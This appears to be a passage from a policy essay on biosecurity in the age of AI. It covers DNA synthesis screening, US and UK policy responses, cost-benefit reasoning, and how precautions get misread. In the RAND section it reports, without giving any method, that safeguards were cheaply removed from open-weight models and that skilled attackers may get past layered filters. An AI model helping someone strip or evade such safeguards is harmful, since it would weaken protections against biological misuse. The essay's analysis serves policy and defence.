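The statement counts the dissenters so that the minister knows the panel is split and whom to question. It mentions trained biologists because a minister who reads only about beginners may conclude that only beginners pose a threat. It doesn't call the danger "grave" or "growing" because these words would add alarm but no information. It also avoids saying how easy any part of an attack would be, for the reason Zawahiri's memo suggests.

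The last sentence shows readers that something has been left out without revealing what it is. The minister can ask for a private briefing, and outside readers know which parts of the reasoning they can't check. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, explain why the names of weak suppliers should be kept secret. They want official disclosures to leave enough doubt that a bad actor can't easily tell which supplier might let an order through.

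### The case for screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company screens an order by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. It then ships, delays or refuses the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls these companies one of the few chokepoints between digital biological knowledge and the physical ability to do harm. Several large suppliers have screened voluntarily for years through a consortium they formed in 2009.

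In FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a large group of scientists, executives and former officials asked Congress on 4 June to make screening compulsory. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, the heads of companies that make synthetic DNA, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is sceptical of many claims about AI. The signatories also asked for suppliers to keep records, so that investigators can trace an order that screening missed and potential attackers know they could be found.

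The letter is a good model of how to argue for a precaution. It acknowledges that the evidence about present threats is "genuinely mixed" and describes the erosion of knowledge barriers as "a real possibility", not a fact. It says that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", because scientists and governments recognised the case for it decades ago, so a reader who thinks the AI companies are exaggerating the threat can still agree with them about DNA screening.

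Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* lists other parts of the bill, including a site at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for testing biosecurity tools and a review of which federal agencies have which powers. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November.

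The White House acted first, with a policy on 5 November. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, as well as benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. The suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

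### Why a cheap measure needs less certainty

People who disagree about a risk can still agree on a measure if it would be worth taking under most of their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's 77 forecasters disagreed widely about the chance of a man-made outbreak in 2028. Before they saw the Active Site results, their median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

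Suppose that such an outbreak would cost $1 trillion and that screening would prevent a tenth of the risk. Both are simplifying assumptions. The yearly benefit of screening is then the probability × 10% × $1 trillion:

| Chance of an outbreak in a year | Yearly benefit of screening |
|---|---|
| 0.005% | $5 million |
| 0.3% | $300 million |
| 1% | $1 billion |

The more a rule costs, the more of the disagreement about risk an official has to settle before adopting it. A rule costing $5 million a year would at least break even by the estimates of about three quarters of the forecasters, so an official could adopt it without working out which of them was right. A rule costing $100 million would be worthwhile for anyone who put the risk above 0.1%, which includes the median forecaster but not the more sceptical ones. For a rule costing $500 million, the official would need good evidence that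 the risk was above 0.5%.

The case for screening depends little on AI. If a third of the median forecaster's 0.3% came from AI, and AI turned out to add nothing, the same arithmetic would put the yearly benefit at $200 million instead of $300 million, still more than the rule's $100 million cost.

However, the result is just as sensitive to the assumption that screening prevents a tenth of the risk. If screening prevented only 2%, the $100 million rule would need a risk of 0.5% a year to break even, higher than the median estimate. For a measure like this, doubts about whether it works matter more than doubts about AI.

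### Does screening work well enough?

Critics of the November policy mostly say that it covers too little. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes three specialists who support screening but see problems with the new rules. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that the rules bind only researchers with federal funding and that some of the important wording is vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules don't apply abroad and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering DNA. She also worries about the many benchtop machines already in use, which the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to take back.

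The gap for private buyers is the easiest to close, since Congress could extend the rules to every supplier. The foreign gap is harder to close because about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. Rules that only the United States enforces would therefore reduce the risk but not remove it. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, arguing that foreign suppliers that want American customers might adopt American standards without a treaty. However, this would not affect suppliers with no interest in the American market.

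Screening also takes money and time. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* says that it produces many false alarms, which people must then review at considerable expense. Esvelt expects a lot of extra work for university biosafety staff. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he says that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

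The companies that support compulsory screening also have a commercial interest in it. According to the policy's preamble, responsible suppliers have had to compete with firms that skip the safeguards, so a universal rule would make their rivals bear costs they already pay themselves. Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. That risk is a reason to have NIST test the screening software independently, as the policy requires, but it gives little reason to doubt the companies' basic complaint that a voluntary system puts careful firms at a disadvantage. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies and signed the open letter, makes that complaint in the title of his article, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

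Given these objections, the November policy by itself may prevent much less than a tenth of the risk, and most of the improvement would probably come from covering private buyers and foreign suppliers. None of the objections implies that screening is useless. Gronvall concludes that screening is necessary but only one tool among many, and that governments should spend more on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any pandemic.

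### RAND's nine measures

RAND's August 2026 strategy, led by Guerra, assumes that someone will get around any single safeguard, so it combines nine measures. Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, partly through better safeguards for open-weight models. One widens screening of products and customers. Two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments. The last three aim to deter attacks through early warning, fast response to outbreaks and better ways to identify who was responsible.

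Different measures work against different attackers. A person working alone may give up if a supplier refuses an order. A state can make its own materials, so RAND expects that only a higher cost or a greater chance of being identified would deter it. The limits of relying on one measure are clearest with open-weight models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra reports that her team found it cheap and easy to remove the safeguards from several of these models, which were nearly as capable as the best closed ones.

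How much additional safeguards help depends on whether the same people get past all of them. Suppose three safeguards each stop half of all attempts. If their failures are unrelated, only one attempt in eight gets through. But if the same skilled people make half of the attempts and get past every safeguard, half of all attempts still get through, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. RAND's mixture of refusal, detection and deterrence is a sensible response, because the skills that help someone evade a filter don't necessarily help them avoid being traced afterwards.

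These measures also have drawbacks. Monitoring how people use AI models raises privacy questions, and sharing warning signs requires a central system that RAND says no single organisation can provide. Several also lose much of their effect if the United States acts alone. A government can't do all nine at once, so it would be reasonable to begin with those that are useful however AI develops.

Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab is mostly a measure of this kind, because it will start with detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports a separate £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens, though it mistakenly gives the amount in euros. The lab will be an independent non-profit. According to the government's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will give £100 million in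 computing, model credits and access to its models, and Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

These contributions give the lab tools it might not otherwise get, but they also make it dependent on companies whose products are part of the concern. That dependence matters less for developing a vaccine than it would for judging how dangerous a model is. Britain has a separate body for judging models, the AI Security Institute, and it would be wise to keep the two jobs apart.

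### How a precaution comes to look like proof

Readers often infer the size of a danger from the size of the response. The June letter was careful, but *Fortune*'s headline said that AI was making it "too easy to design and create bioweapons" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), although the article itself quoted the letter's words about a "real possibility". The Decoder's headline, *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, also went further than the letter. The letter says that AI outperforms virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, which is not evidence of how well AI can coach amateurs.

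Accounts of the government measures also emphasized AI more than the official documents did. The White House issued its November policy under an order about the safety of biological research in general, but 王 opens with the growing worry that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to create. The Hindustan Times says that one of the British lab's two main aims is to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The British government's text mentions AI-enabled risks, but the first tasks it lists are detection and medicines.

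Officials can't control headlines, but they can make a precaution harder to misread. The most useful step is to give the reason for the measure in the same sentence as the measure, for example "we are requiring screening because it is cheap and would help against accidents and attacks of every kind". A reader who sees only "we are requiring screening because of AI" will naturally assume that the government has found evidence of a threat. It also helps to say whether the government would have done the same without AI. If so, the measure is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

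Assessors can also mistake a precaution for independent evidence of danger. Suppose a government requires screening partly because AI companies are worried, and the companies then cite the new law as a sign that governments take the danger seriously. An assessor who treats the companies' worry and the law as independent evidence would count the same worry twice. Recording why each measure was adopted, and on what evidence, would let later assessors spot this.

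People may also make the reverse mistake and conclude that the danger has passed when a company loosens its filters or a government lets a rule lapse. The reason may only be that the measure was blocking too much legitimate work, so the company or government should state its reason in the announcement.

### Why reviews and triggers should come first

When officials introduce a measure, they should announce a date for reviewing the evidence and the results that would trigger an earlier review. Critics will attribute any later tightening of the rules to panic and any loosening to industry pressure, but these charges are harder to make if the government said in advance which results would lead to which changes.

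Naming triggers early also forces officials to allow for the time it takes to introduce a safeguard. If that takes 29 months and officials wait for proof of serious danger before starting, the safeguard will arrive 29 months too late. The trigger has to be an earlier sign, such as a trial in which current models clearly help beginners, even though some early signs will turn out to be false alarms.

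The November policy requires a review at least every four years. That is a long time to go without reviewing rules about a threat that AI may be changing, given that ChatGPT was only four years old when the policy came out. NTI wants Congress to have the screening rules reviewed every two years. An even shorter interval might suit the assessment of AI models, while the rules for suppliers could stay stable enough for companies to plan around.

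Reviewers also need measurable targets, and Monrad and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, propose three for 2030. More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen orders and customers, 90% of providers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and buying DNA should stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers. The first two targets could only justify tightening a rule, so the third is valuable because it gives reviewers a reason to loosen one that hurts research. Officials could publish the overall percentages without naming the suppliers that failed.

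Deadlines work only if someone notices when the government misses them. American companies were due to start meeting a stricter screening standard on 13 October 2026, based on what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance on how to do this had still not appeared eleven days before that date. A government should therefore also say what happens if a review doesn't take place. A cheap measure such as screening should stay in force, because keeping it a little too long does little harm. A ban on publishing some kind of research should lapse unless officials renew it, since a ban that nobody can still justify may otherwise last for years.
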